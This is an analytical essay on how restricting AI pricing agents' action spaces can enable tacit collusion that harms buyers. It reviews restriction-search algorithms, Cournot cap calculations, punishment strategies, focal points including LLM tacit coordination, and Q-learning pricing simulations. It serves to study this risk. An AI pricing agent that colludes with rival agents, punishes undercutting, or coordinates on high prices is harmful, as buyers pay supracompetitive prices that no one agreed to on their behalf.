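# When Restricting AI Agents' Choices Helps Them Collude Against Third Parties

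## How forbidding actions can help agents and hurt outsiders

In game theory and computer science, an agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of a goal, such as a driver, a firm, or a program that sets a firm's prices. An agent's action space is the set of actions it is able or allowed to take. A restriction is a rule or technical limit that removes some of those actions, such as a speed limit, a production quota, or a line of code that keeps a pricing program from going below a certain price.

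A lone agent that chooses well gains nothing from a restriction, since it could always have ignored the options that the restriction removes. In a group, however, a rule that binds everyone changes what each agent can expect from the others, and sometimes all the agents end up better off with fewer options. The same rule can hurt third parties, or outsiders, who are affected by the agents' choices but are not among the agents. In a market where the agents are sellers, for example, the buyers are outsiders. If sellers gain from a rule because it keeps prices up, buyers pay for that gain, and the rule has the same effect as a cartel even if nobody intended it.

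Pricing algorithms are the main case here because someone has to design their action spaces. A designer may restrict the program to a price grid, which is a finite list of prices, with the gap between neighbouring prices called the tick. The designer may also set how often the program can change its price. These are ordinary engineering decisions, and it is hard to tell just by looking at one whether it will hurt buyers. Applying one method to two small games shows why.

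### A road that everyone is better off without

In *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, Oesterle and Sharon (2022) ask which actions a governing body should forbid for all players alike so that self-interested players reach a better outcome. The outcome they reach is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for anyone.

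The first example is Braess' paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which closing a road can speed up traffic. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) works through a small network where this happens. Drivers have two ordinary routes from one end to the other. Each route has one road that slows down as it fills and one long road that takes the same time however many cars use it. A short link between the routes lets drivers skip both long roads. Every driver takes the link, so the two roads that slow down become crowded, and the average trip takes about 17 units of time. When the link is closed, drivers split evenly between the two routes and the average trip falls to about 15.

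Oesterle and Sharon reduce this to a two-player game in which each player chooses a, b or c. Action b represents the shortcut. It is the best choice whatever the other player does, so both players choose it and each gets a payoff of 1. If b is forbidden, one player picks a, the other picks c, and each gets 2. Both players would have preferred to give up b together, but neither gained by giving it up alone. With the ban, they don't need to trust each other to do so.

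The ban does not produce the highest total payoff. If exactly one player uses b, the two payoffs add up to 5. But b is the best reply to b and gives each player only 1, so the player who avoids b gets at most 1 and the other gets at least 4. Reaching that outcome would require different rules for different players. Oesterle and Sharon exclude such rules, partly for fairness and partly because a governing body could then make the problem trivial by leaving each player only one permitted action.

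Not every ban helps the players. In another three-action game that Oesterle constructs, both players settle on action c and get 4 each. If c is forbidden, the best remaining equilibrium gives them 2 each. The effect of the road closure also depends on where drivers start and finish. In a slightly larger version of the network, closing the same link lengthens the average trip from 25 to 26 if the drivers are travelling between two other points.

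### Searching for the best restriction

The formal version is short. All players share an action space A. A restriction is any subset R of A, containing the actions that remain allowed, and the restricted game is the old game with the same payoffs and with choices confined to R. A social utility function u attaches a number to every combination of actions. The score of a restriction is then

S(R) = the lowest value of u among the Nash equilibria of the restricted game.

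The score is based on the lowest equilibrium because a game can have several equilibria, and a governing body that can only forbid actions cannot pick among them. In the matrix game, forbidding b raises the score from 2 to 4.

When actions are quantities on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many subsets to try. SOAR (Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor), the algorithm that Oesterle and Sharon propose, narrows the search to rules that forbid something players actually do in the worst equilibrium. A rule that forbids only unused actions cannot improve the score, because it leaves that equilibrium in place: players who did not want to switch before now have fewer actions to switch to.

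SOAR starts with everything allowed and finds the worst equilibrium. For each action in that equilibrium, it creates a new candidate rule that also forbids a small interval around the action. It then treats every candidate the same way, until there is nothing left to forbid, and returns the candidate with the highest score. Oesterle and Sharon prove that this search finds an optimal restriction if every restricted game has an equilibrium and the intervals are small enough. The search also requires a subroutine that finds the worst equilibrium, and they build one for games with quadratic payoffs, which include the continuous games they test.

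The proofs hold for any social utility function u, whatever it measures. This generality is a strength of the method, but it also causes the difficulty in the paper's next example.

### Two firms and a forbidden quantity

The Cournot game is a standard economic model from 1838 in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. In Oesterle and Sharon's version, two firms make the same good at a cost of 12 per unit. If they make q1 and q2 units, the price is 120 − q1 − q2, so the first firm's profit is q1 × (108 − q1 − q2). Its best reply to a rival making q2 units is to make 54 − q2/2. Each firm's output is a best reply to the other's only when both make 36 units. The price is then 48, and each firm's profit is 36 × 36 = 1,296.

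If each firm's output is capped at 27, both firms produce exactly 27, because a firm whose rival makes 27 would prefer to make 40.5. The price rises to 66 and each firm earns 27 × 54 = 1,458, which is 12.5% more than without the cap. Both firms gain, as both drivers did. Oesterle and Sharon remark that a restriction that benefits every player, as in these examples, makes "a very strong case for using such restrictions".

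The cap of 27 units per firm reproduces the monopoly outcome. Someone who owned both firms would choose total output Q to maximise Q × (108 − Q), which gives 54 units, or 27 per firm.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price when the market game is played once, in this case 48. It is competitive only in a relative sense, since with just two firms it is still four times the unit cost. The monopoly price, here 66, maximises the sellers' joint profit. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one. The collusion index measures where a price lies between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1). A price of 57 would have an index of 0.5, and the cap raises this market's index from 0 to 1.

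Oesterle and Sharon report the profits but not consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay. With this demand curve, consumer surplus equals half the square of total output, so we can calculate it from their numbers.

| | No restriction | Each firm capped at 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 72 | 54 |
| Price | 48 | 66 |
| Joint profit | 2,592 | 2,916 |
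| Consumer surplus | 2,592 | 1,458 |
| Total surplus | 5,184 | 4,374 |

The firms gain 324 between them and the buyers lose 1,134, three and a half times as much. Most of the buyers' loss is a transfer of 972 to the firms, because buyers still buy 54 units and pay 18 more for each. The rest of the damage comes from the 18 units that the firms no longer make, although buyers valued each one at 48 or more and it would have cost only 12 to make. Losing those sales costs the buyers 162 and the firms 648, but the firms still come out ahead because they gain 972 from the higher price.

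A cap is not even the mildest rule that gets this result. The optimal restriction that Oesterle and Sharon derive for this game forbids only the quantities between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108. In their tests on Cournot games of many sizes, SOAR found restrictions of about that extent and raised profits by about 12.5% each time. Under such a rule a firm may still make 60 units, or 100. It just has no reason to. A firm that jumped over the forbidden range would flood the market and push the price down so far that it would earn no more than it does at 27. (At exactly 54 units it would earn the same 1,458, so the forbidden range has to be a hair wider to settle the matter.)

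Oesterle measures the burden of a rule by the share of actions it removes and holds that, other things equal, removing fewer is better. This is a sensible measure of how much the rule limits the agents' freedom, but it doesn't show how much the rule harms outsiders. Here, a rule that leaves three quarters of the options open leads to the full monopoly price.

### Whose welfare counts

For the players, the road and the market work the same way. Each player harms the other by pursuing its own interest, and the ban stops this. But the time lost when an extra car slows other drivers benefits nobody, whereas when a firm makes an extra unit and lowers the price, buyers keep the revenue its rival loses on each sale. The matrix game has no outsiders, and the Cournot game represents the buyers only through the price formula.

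Oesterle and Sharon could have counted buyers within their framework. They define social utility as the view of whoever imposes the restriction and note that it need not depend on the players' payoffs, but for the rest of the paper they set it equal to the sum of those payoffs. If buyers were counted, the same search would reject the cap.

The Cournot game is a textbook exercise that the paper uses to test an algorithm, and nobody has proposed to cap anything. These points seem right as a defence of the algorithm, but they are a weaker defence of the label "social", which the later work keeps.

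In a doctoral thesis that develops the approach at length, Oesterle states explicitly that a governing body's objective may include matters other than the agents' welfare, or have nothing to do with it. A traffic authority might want less noise, for instance. Yet Oesterle never mentions consumers when discussing the Cournot game. In one demonstration, a program called a restrictor watches two firms until their outputs settle, estimates demand and cost from what it has observed, and then forbids a range of quantities. Both firms' profits jump, which is much the same result a cartel manager would aim for, but Oesterle presents the jump as a gain in social welfare. The documentation for the accompanying software, drama-wrapper's *Cournot Game*, describes the purpose of the restriction in the same words.

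A more general principle in the thesis has the same problem. Oesterle suggests, as a "relatively unquestionable" objective, that a governing body should always act when it can raise every agent's reward at once. This is hard to fault for drivers on a congested network, but for sellers it means fixing prices. Requiring equal treatment would not prevent this, since the cap treats the two firms identically and splits the monopoly profit evenly between them. In discussing ethics, Oesterle assumes that the objective embodies the "greater good" and concedes that this presumes agreement among all the agents involved. The two firms would readily agree, but the buyers are not agents in the model, so their agreement is not required.

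The habit of counting only the agents began for understandable reasons. In the 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws for artificial agents, which are rules that a designer sets before a system starts running so that programs with separate tasks can work side by side without a central controller. According to Oesterle, their aim was for multiple programs to coexist successfully, and they allowed for the possibility that some agents would break the law. A rule that warehouse robots keep to the right is one example. If the worst that can happen is that the robots get in each other's way, then adding up how well the robots do is a reasonable measure of success. Oesterle objects to fixed laws for other reasons. They either leave the agents little autonomy or fail when agents come up with strategies the designer did not foresee. The proposed remedy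 is a governing program that watches the agents and revises its restrictions as they adapt, which makes the rules better at reaching whatever objective they serve.

Some research that doesn't forbid actions also counts only the agents' own welfare. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) changes what agents want and leaves their options alone. Its agents learn to care partly about one another's losses, in order to lower the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the agents' total loss in the worst equilibrium to the lowest total they could reach together. The method improved results for each agent and for the group on several problems, including a traffic network with Braess' paradox. But the ratio includes only the agents' losses. Two sellers who learned to weigh each other's profits equally with their own would behave like a single merged firm.

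### When cooperation counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and defines collusion as undesirable cooperation. Under this definition, the agents' conduct alone doesn't determine whether they are colluding. For example, two players who both hold back for their mutual benefit are colluding if they withhold output that buyers wanted, but not if they give up a crowded shortcut.

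Economists usually mean something narrower, tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Sustaining it normally takes repeated dealings. Suppose there is no cap, and the two Cournot firms hold their output at 27 by mutual restraint. Either firm could profit for a while from a deviation, which is a departure from the collusive price or quantity for its own gain, usually by undercutting. The threat of punishment, a response by rivals that makes a deviation unprofitable over time, deters this. Whether the threat works depends on the firm's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with a discount factor near 0 gives little weight to later punishment, so it deviates.

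Under the cap, each firm picks its best permitted quantity every time and punishes nobody, yet buyers still pay the monopoly price of 66. An investigator who searched the firms' conduct for threats or retaliation would find two firms competing as hard as the rule allows. It is not obvious that they are colluding by the economists' definition, since the cap keeps the price as high as collusion would.

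Q-learning is a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. It can estimate values only for actions that its designer lets it try. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by following a better fixed rule in hindsight, so it also depends on which actions count as available. Each Cournot firm has no regret if only the quantities that the cap permits are counted, but its regret is about 182 per round if every quantity it could physically produce is counted, because it would have made that much more profit by producing 40.5 units while its rival stayed at 27.

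## What a restriction does to the gain from undercutting

Without a cap, each Cournot firm that holds its output at 27 passes up that extra profit of about 182 every round, so tacit collusion lasts only if taking the profit would later cost the firm more. A restriction can change both the profit and the later cost, often in opposite directions, so we should calculate both before calling any particular rule harmful.

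### The condition for tacit collusion

Economists usually study this with a repeated game, in which the same firms play the same market game repeatedly with no known last round. The simplest strategy comes from Friedman's (1971) *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Every firm keeps to the collusive quantity as long as all the others have. After any deviation, all of them switch permanently to the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. The threat is credible because no firm can gain by departing from that equilibrium on its own.

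Three profits matter. Let C be a firm's profit per round under collusion, D its profit in the round when it makes its best deviation, and P its profit per round during punishment. Let δ be the discount factor. A firm that keeps colluding earns C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A firm that deviates earns D once and P from then on, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, or

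δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The numerator is what a firm gains in the round it deviates. The denominator is how far its profit falls once punishment starts. With a lower threshold, even fairly impatient firms can collude.

In the Cournot game C is 27 × 54 = 1,458, D is 40.5 × 40.5 = 1,640.25 and P is 1,296. The threshold is therefore 182.25/344.25, or about 0.529. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) derive the same threshold, 9/17, in *Quotas and the Stability of Implicit Collusion* for any two firms with equal constant costs and a straight-line demand curve.

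If a firm discounts the future only because money earns interest, a discount factor of 0.529 corresponds to an interest rate of 89% per round, so firms that set their output every month would easily meet this threshold. But firms may also doubt that the market will last, and a pricing program has whatever discount factor its designer gave it. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) points out another problem, which is that predictions of this kind assume that all the players know the exact discount factor and know that the others know it.

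*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), uses the threshold to compare markets, which is a safer use of it. The lower the threshold, the easier it is to collude. Firms that clear the threshold still may not collude, because competing in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

A restriction can lower D by removing deviations, and it can raise P by removing punishments. It can also make deviations easier to see, or single out one outcome for the firms to settle on. The formula includes neither of these last two effects.

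### Caps from loose to strict

Suppose a rule caps each firm's output at 36 units. Competing firms make 36 units each, so the rule allows what they already do. A regulator who looked only at competitive play would conclude that the rule was harmless.

The restriction does affect firms that are trying to collude. A firm whose rival makes 27 units can now deviate to at most 36 units, which earns it 36 × 45 = 1,620 instead of 1,640.25. The punishment profit is still 1,296. By our calculation, the threshold falls from 0.529 to 162/324, or exactly 0.5.

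However, the cap harms buyers only slightly. Without it, firms with a discount factor of 0.5 cannot sustain the full monopoly price, but they can sustain a slightly lower one, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* explains. In this market, they could produce about 27.5 units each and keep the price at 64.9, and the cap lets them raise it to 66. Firms with a discount factor above 0.529 could already charge 66, so the cap doesn't change their price.

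Tighter caps have a different effect. For a cap of k units, with k above 27 and no higher than 36, a firm that deviates makes k units while its rival makes 27, and during punishment both firms make k. So D = k(81 − k) and P = k(108 − 2k). This gives D − C = (k − 27)(54 − k) and D − P = k(k − 27), and the threshold simplifies to

(54 − k)/k.

This threshold rises as the cap gets tighter, because tightening the cap weakens the punishment faster than it reduces the gain from deviating. At k = 30, a firm gains only 72 by deviating, but punishment costs it only 18 a round, because competing under the cap already earns it 1,440. The threshold is then 0.8.

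The table gives our calculations for several caps. Its last column shows the highest price that firms with a discount factor of 0.6 could sustain while sharing output equally.

| Cap per firm | Deviation profit D | Punishment profit P | Threshold | Price if firms compete | Highest price at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,640.25 | 1,296 | 0.529 | 48 | 66 |
| 36 | 1,620 | 1,296 | 0.5 | 48 | 66 |
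| 33 | 1,584 | 1,386 | 0.636 | 54 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 1,530 | 1,440 | 0.8 | 60 | 60 |
| 28 | 1,484 | 1,456 | 0.929 | 64 | 64 |
| 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 | none needed | 66 | 66 |

Whether a cap of 30 is good for buyers depends on what the firms were doing before. If they were competing, it raises the price from 48 to 60. If they were colluding with a discount factor of 0.6, it breaks up the collusion and lowers the price from 66 to 60. More patient firms, with a discount factor of 0.8 or higher, keep colluding at 66 despite the cap.

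A mild restriction can therefore help or hinder collusion, while a strict one makes it unnecessary. With a cap of 28, firms charge 64 even when they compete, so the threshold's rise to 0.929 hardly matters to buyers. That cap is nearly the worst rule for buyers, even though it would rank as the best protection against collusion in the table if judged by the threshold alone.

### Capping only one firm

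Rotemberg and Saloner study a rule that binds firms unequally, an import quota that limits a foreign seller but not its domestic rival. When firms choose quantities, a loose quota can help collusion but not hurt it. In the Cournot market here, a quota between 36 and 40.5 units would reduce the foreign firm's gain from deviating without weakening its ability to punish. The foreign firm would then accept a slightly smaller share of the collusive output, so the domestic firm could take a larger share and would have more to lose by deviating.

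Only an extremely tight quota prevents this kind of collusion. For firms at the 9/17 threshold, Rotemberg and Saloner find that the monopoly price is unsustainable with a quota of 1% of the output sold under perfect competition, but sustainable with a quota of 1.5%. The cutoff is therefore between about 1.1 and 1.6 units, in a market where buyers would take 108 units if the price equaled cost. With so few imports, the domestic firm is nearly a monopolist anyway.

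The result changes if the two firms sell an identical good and compete by setting prices. Without a quota, a firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole market and doubles its profit for one round. Punishment then drives the price down to cost and profit to zero, so the threshold for sustaining the monopoly price is 0.5. Under a quota, the foreign firm can punish only by selling everything it is allowed to import, and the domestic firm still earns a profit from the remaining customers. If the quota is half of what buyers would purchase at a price equal to cost, the threshold rises to about 0.62. Tighter quotas make the monopoly price even harder to sustain, although prices eventually rise again because the domestic firm faces so little competition.

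Ivaldi and colleagues find that equal limits on capacity can also either help or hinder collusion, because a firm with little spare capacity gains less by undercutting but can do less to punish a rival that undercuts. Unequal limits hinder collusion in the model they work through, because the larger firm gains more by undercutting and loses less from the punishment that follows. In that model, two price-setting firms can together supply more than the market needs, but the smaller firm cannot supply all of it. If the smaller firm has a fraction λ of the larger firm's capacity, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + λ). This is 0.5 when the firms are equal and 0.667 when one is half the size of the other.

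The equal treatment that Oesterle and Sharon require may well be fair to the sellers, but it also preserves the symmetry that makes collusion easiest in this model.

### Harsher punishments

All the Cournot thresholds so far assume Friedman's punishment, which is fairly mild because each firm still earns 1,296 a round after a deviation. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Dilip Abreu, 1986) shows that the best symmetric punishment has two phases, a stick and a carrot. First the firms flood the market, which lowers all their profits, and then they go back to colluding. If a firm refuses to take part in the flooding, the firms repeat it in the next round.

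Under the conditions in the MIT OpenCourseWare chapter, the best punishment in the uncapped market is for both firms to make 45 units for one round. The price falls to 30 and each firm earns 810. A firm that deviates from 27 units still gains 182.25, but it now loses 1,458 − 810 = 648 in the next round. The threshold is 182.25/648, or about 0.281.

The firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A firm could cut its output to 31.5 units during the flooding and earn 992.25 instead of 810, a gain of 182.25. But this would delay the return to collusion by a round, which would cost it 648. These numbers are the same as before, so a discount factor of 0.281 is enough here too.

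The cap of 36 rules out a stick of 45 units, and no other punishment can take its place. Even if its rival produces as much as the cap allows, a firm can still earn 1,296 by producing 36 units itself. Friedman's punishment is therefore the harshest available, and the threshold is 0.5. That makes collusion easier for firms that used Friedman's punishment, whose threshold was 0.529, but harder for firms that used Abreu's, whose threshold was 0.281. If the firms that used Abreu's had a discount factor of 0.4, the highest price they could sustain with equal shares would fall from 66 to 62.4.

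The same reasoning applies to every cap below 36, so if the firms chose a different punishment, only the threshold in the first row of the table would change.

It isn't clear which punishment to expect. Rotemberg and Saloner defend the gentler one partly by arguing that once a punishment starts, managers will want to signal that they will charge only the one-shot equilibrium price. If that signal is credible, harsher threats stop working. But Ivaldi and colleagues mention an antitrust case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival's ships. Whether pricing algorithms learn to punish at all is a separate empirical question.

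*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies Abreu's general condition to learning agents: the gain from deviating must never exceed the loss from the punishment that follows. The paper counts an outcome as collusive only if such punishments sustain it and a third party is worse off than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Requiring harm to a third party improves on looking at profits alone, but a restriction can move the equilibrium that serves as the baseline. Under a cap of 30, the one-shot equilibrium price is itself 60, so buyers who pay 60 are no worse off and the outcome does not count as collusive. Measuring the cap's harm requires comparing 60 with the uncapped price of 48.

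### Seeing a deviation

The formula assumes that firms notice a deviation at once. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) examines how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain and a bad round might be due to cheating or bad luck.

Ivaldi and colleagues use a simplified version of their model in which two firms sell an identical good and set prices, but each sees only its own price and sales. In any round, there are no customers with probability μ, so a firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether its rival undercut it. If firms always assumed that there had been no customers, each would undercut because it would go unpunished. To sustain high prices, they therefore have to start a price war after every round in which a firm sells nothing, even though in equilibrium nobody ever cheats.

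Collusion is then possible only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(2(1 − μ)). With no uncertainty, the threshold is 0.5. If demand vanishes in a quarter of rounds, it is 0.667, and if demand vanishes in half of them or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Price wars, during which buyers pay a price equal to cost, also have to be longer when demand vanishes more often. We calculate from this model that firms with a discount factor of 0.9 need price wars of two rounds if demand vanishes in one round in ten, and eight rounds if it vanishes in four in ten.

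A restriction that makes cheating easier to recognise takes some of this protection away from buyers. Suppose the Cournot firms see the market price but not each other's output, and random changes in demand move the price by three or four units either way. A firm that makes 29 units instead of 27 earns an extra 50 and lowers the price by only 2, which its rival could easily attribute to chance. If a rule permits only two quantities, 27 and 36, the smallest possible deviation lowers the price by 9, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. The formula does not account for this difference. D is 1,620 and P is 1,296, as under the cap of 36, so the threshold is 0.5 in both cases.

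Businesses can do something similar with ordinary commercial rules. Ivaldi and colleagues report accusations that record companies tried to make deviations easier to detect by selling their discs in only a few price categories, instead of pricing each composer or recording separately. They also cite research on manufacturers that dictate retail prices. Uniform prices across local shops can make it easier for manufacturers to notice when a rival departs from a collusive price.

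### Settling on an outcome

Even patient firms that can see everything have to arrive at the same outcome without discussing it. If the Cournot firms have a discount factor of 0.6 and no cap, they can sustain any equal output from 27 to 36 units each, and the theory gives them no way to choose among these. Ivaldi and colleagues say that economics offers little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach.

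Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his best-known example, as retold by the American Economic Association, people have to meet a partner in New York City without having arranged a place or time. They would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, hoping their partners had the same idea. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, an outcome that stands out as the natural answer even though nobody arranged it.

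A restriction can create a focal point by removing the alternatives. If only 27 and 36 are permitted, a firm that wants to limit its output has to choose 27, and its rival knows this. Someone who chose the two quantities for simplicity would still have settled much of what cartel members otherwise have to negotiate.

Language models seem to be good at finding focal points, except on some questions involving numbers, which matters for prices. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players try to pick the same answer without communicating. They scored each group by the chance that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer. The models often did as well as people or better, but they consistently failed on questions that required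 common sense about numbers or a feel for what stands out in a particular culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models in mixed groups did.

The main analysis covers open-weight models well behind the current best ones, so the failures with numbers may not last. While they persist, models choosing from a wide range of prices may have trouble converging on one, and a short list would make that easier. Sellers in a cartel must also keep to the price once they converge on it. In these question games nobody gains by giving a different answer from the others, but a seller that has found the collusive price still earns more that round by undercutting it.

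## How pricing algorithms learn high prices

A pricing program may pass up the extra profit from undercutting because it has learned that undercutting provokes a costly response, or because it has never learned that undercutting is profitable. Buyers pay the same high price either way, but the effect of restricting the program's choices depends on which reason applies. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of one algorithm, Q-learning.

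### Q-learning, one step at a time

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. A state is all the information the program uses to choose an action. In the main pricing simulations, the state is the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the previous period, and the action is the seller's next price. The number in a cell, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing the best prices from then on.

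In each period, the program looks up the row for the current state and usually picks the price with the highest number. It then observes its profit π and the next state s′, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × the highest number in row s′)

Here δ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest experience counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell contains 6.00. The program earns 0.30, and the highest number in the next row is 6.20. The latest experience gives a value of 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19, so the cell moves from 6.00 to about 6.03. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one cell.

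A program that always picked the highest number would never learn about prices that looked bad at the start. So with probability ε, the program explores by picking a price at random. Designers usually make ε shrink over time. If ε = e^(−βt) with β = 0.000004, the program still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

Under certain conditions, this procedure provably finds the best policy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. No such guarantee exists when two programs learn at once, because each program's rival keeps changing. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out what they learn.

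### The simulated duopoly

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this for two sellers with similar but not identical products. Firm i sells

q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / (e^((a − p_1)/μ) + e^((a − p_2)/μ) + 1)

units per period. The parameter a measures the quality of the products, μ measures how different buyers find them, and the 1 represents the option of buying neither. With a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that each firm earns 0.223 per period at the first price and 0.338 at the second, or 51% more. By the usual formula for consumer surplus with this kind of demand, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs buyers about 0.39 per period and earns the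 two firms 0.23 between them.

Each program chooses from 15 prices between 1.428 and 1.970, spaced about 0.039 apart. Two sellers with 15 prices each give 225 possible states, so each program has a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The discount factor is 0.95, well above the threshold of about 0.4 needed in theory to sustain collusion at the monopoly price in this market with Friedman's permanent punishment.

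Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods, which typically took between 400,000 and several million periods. They measured profit on a scale from 0% for the competitive profit to 100% for the monopoly profit. The average was between 70% and 90% across the combinations, and 85% in the setting they examined most closely. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs could not communicate and were not designed to collude.

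Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not show that the programs have learned to collude. They tested whether prices fell when collusion was impossible, or at least irrational. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that no program could respond to a rival's price cut, profits were close to the competitive level.

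Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, so on the same exploration schedule a program tests each cell 225 times as often on average. The program loses the ability to punish, but it also gets a much more accurate estimate of what undercutting earns. Changing the discount factor also affects how quickly the table updates. Calvano and colleagues use this to explain why profits rose slightly again when they lowered the discount factor further.

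### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues got their main evidence from another test. Once two programs had settled, the researchers forced one to charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. Then they let it choose freely again.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period. Both prices then climbed back to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven periods. If both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first program lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpret the rival's response as punishment. It resembles Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy, but the punishment is milder and prices return to their high level gradually.

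Two details support their reading. After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price before raising their prices again, which would be odd if prices were just returning to their usual level. Across settings, programs that responded more harshly to cuts also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.76.

### The same response to a price rise

Several researchers have since shown that prices can dip and recover without any punishment. Den Boer and colleagues studied a version with only two prices, which is small enough to work through every strategy. They found pairs of non-collusive strategies that produce the same pattern after a forced price cut. They also found many sessions that ended at high prices without a collusive equilibrium to support them.

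In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) forced prices up instead of down, and a price war still followed. They note that this can happen in equilibrium, since a strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price. But it would be strange for a cartel to start a price war because one member had raised its price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the most thorough audit so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, froze the tables to stop learning, and ran a series of tests. The mean collusion index was 0.668. The forced price cut had the effect Calvano and colleagues had reported, and it lost money in 92% of pairs. On average, the program that cut its price gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

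The researchers then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price in response, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices usually returned to their old level.

The reason is that, once the tables are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the two tables together determine where prices go from each of the 225 states. In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 states led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their old prices 70% of the time, taking about 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned 99% of the time, in about five periods on average.

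Calvano and colleagues had already found that in 92% of their sessions every state led back to the long-run prices. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after any accident. So the two groups agree on what happens after a price cut but disagree on whether the response exists to protect the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each program with an opponent that followed Friedman's strategy of permanent punishment. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this opponent and triggered the punishment. The programs had never met such an opponent in training, so the result is weaker evidence than it may seem, but it does show that they had not learned any general lesson about the consequences of provoking a rival.

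What the programs learned did not transfer to new partners either. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the mean index fell by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) had found the same breakdown. When Calvano and colleagues (2020) swapped partners, profit gains also fell, from 85% to about 20%. But their programs kept learning, and the new pairs returned to high prices in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

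### Does undercutting pay?

In the audit's most important test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso directly calculated each program's most profitable plan against its rival's frozen table, allowing for all the rival's reactions. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own plan. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best reply.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium along the prices charged, and that programs missed out on only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible. They read the earlier check as testing whether a program could gain by changing its price once, starting from the usual prices, and then returning to its old strategy. A profitable plan involves moving away from the usual prices and continuing to choose differently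 afterwards.

Collusion in the economists' sense requires that no deviation be profitable, so showing that one crude deviation is unprofitable is not enough. Most of these pairs fail that standard. How badly they fail is less certain, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million periods instead of using the original stopping rule. When they trained five more pairs by that rule, the average gain from the best plan for deviating was still 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample. A real competitor would also find it hard to achieve this gain, since calculating the best plan requires knowing the rival's entire table.

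In their view, "collusion survives because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". Every program does try low prices many times during training, but mostly while its rival is also choosing at random, so it learns how well a low price does against random prices. By the time the rival has settled into a pattern worth exploiting, the program has nearly stopped exploring and large parts of its table are out of date.

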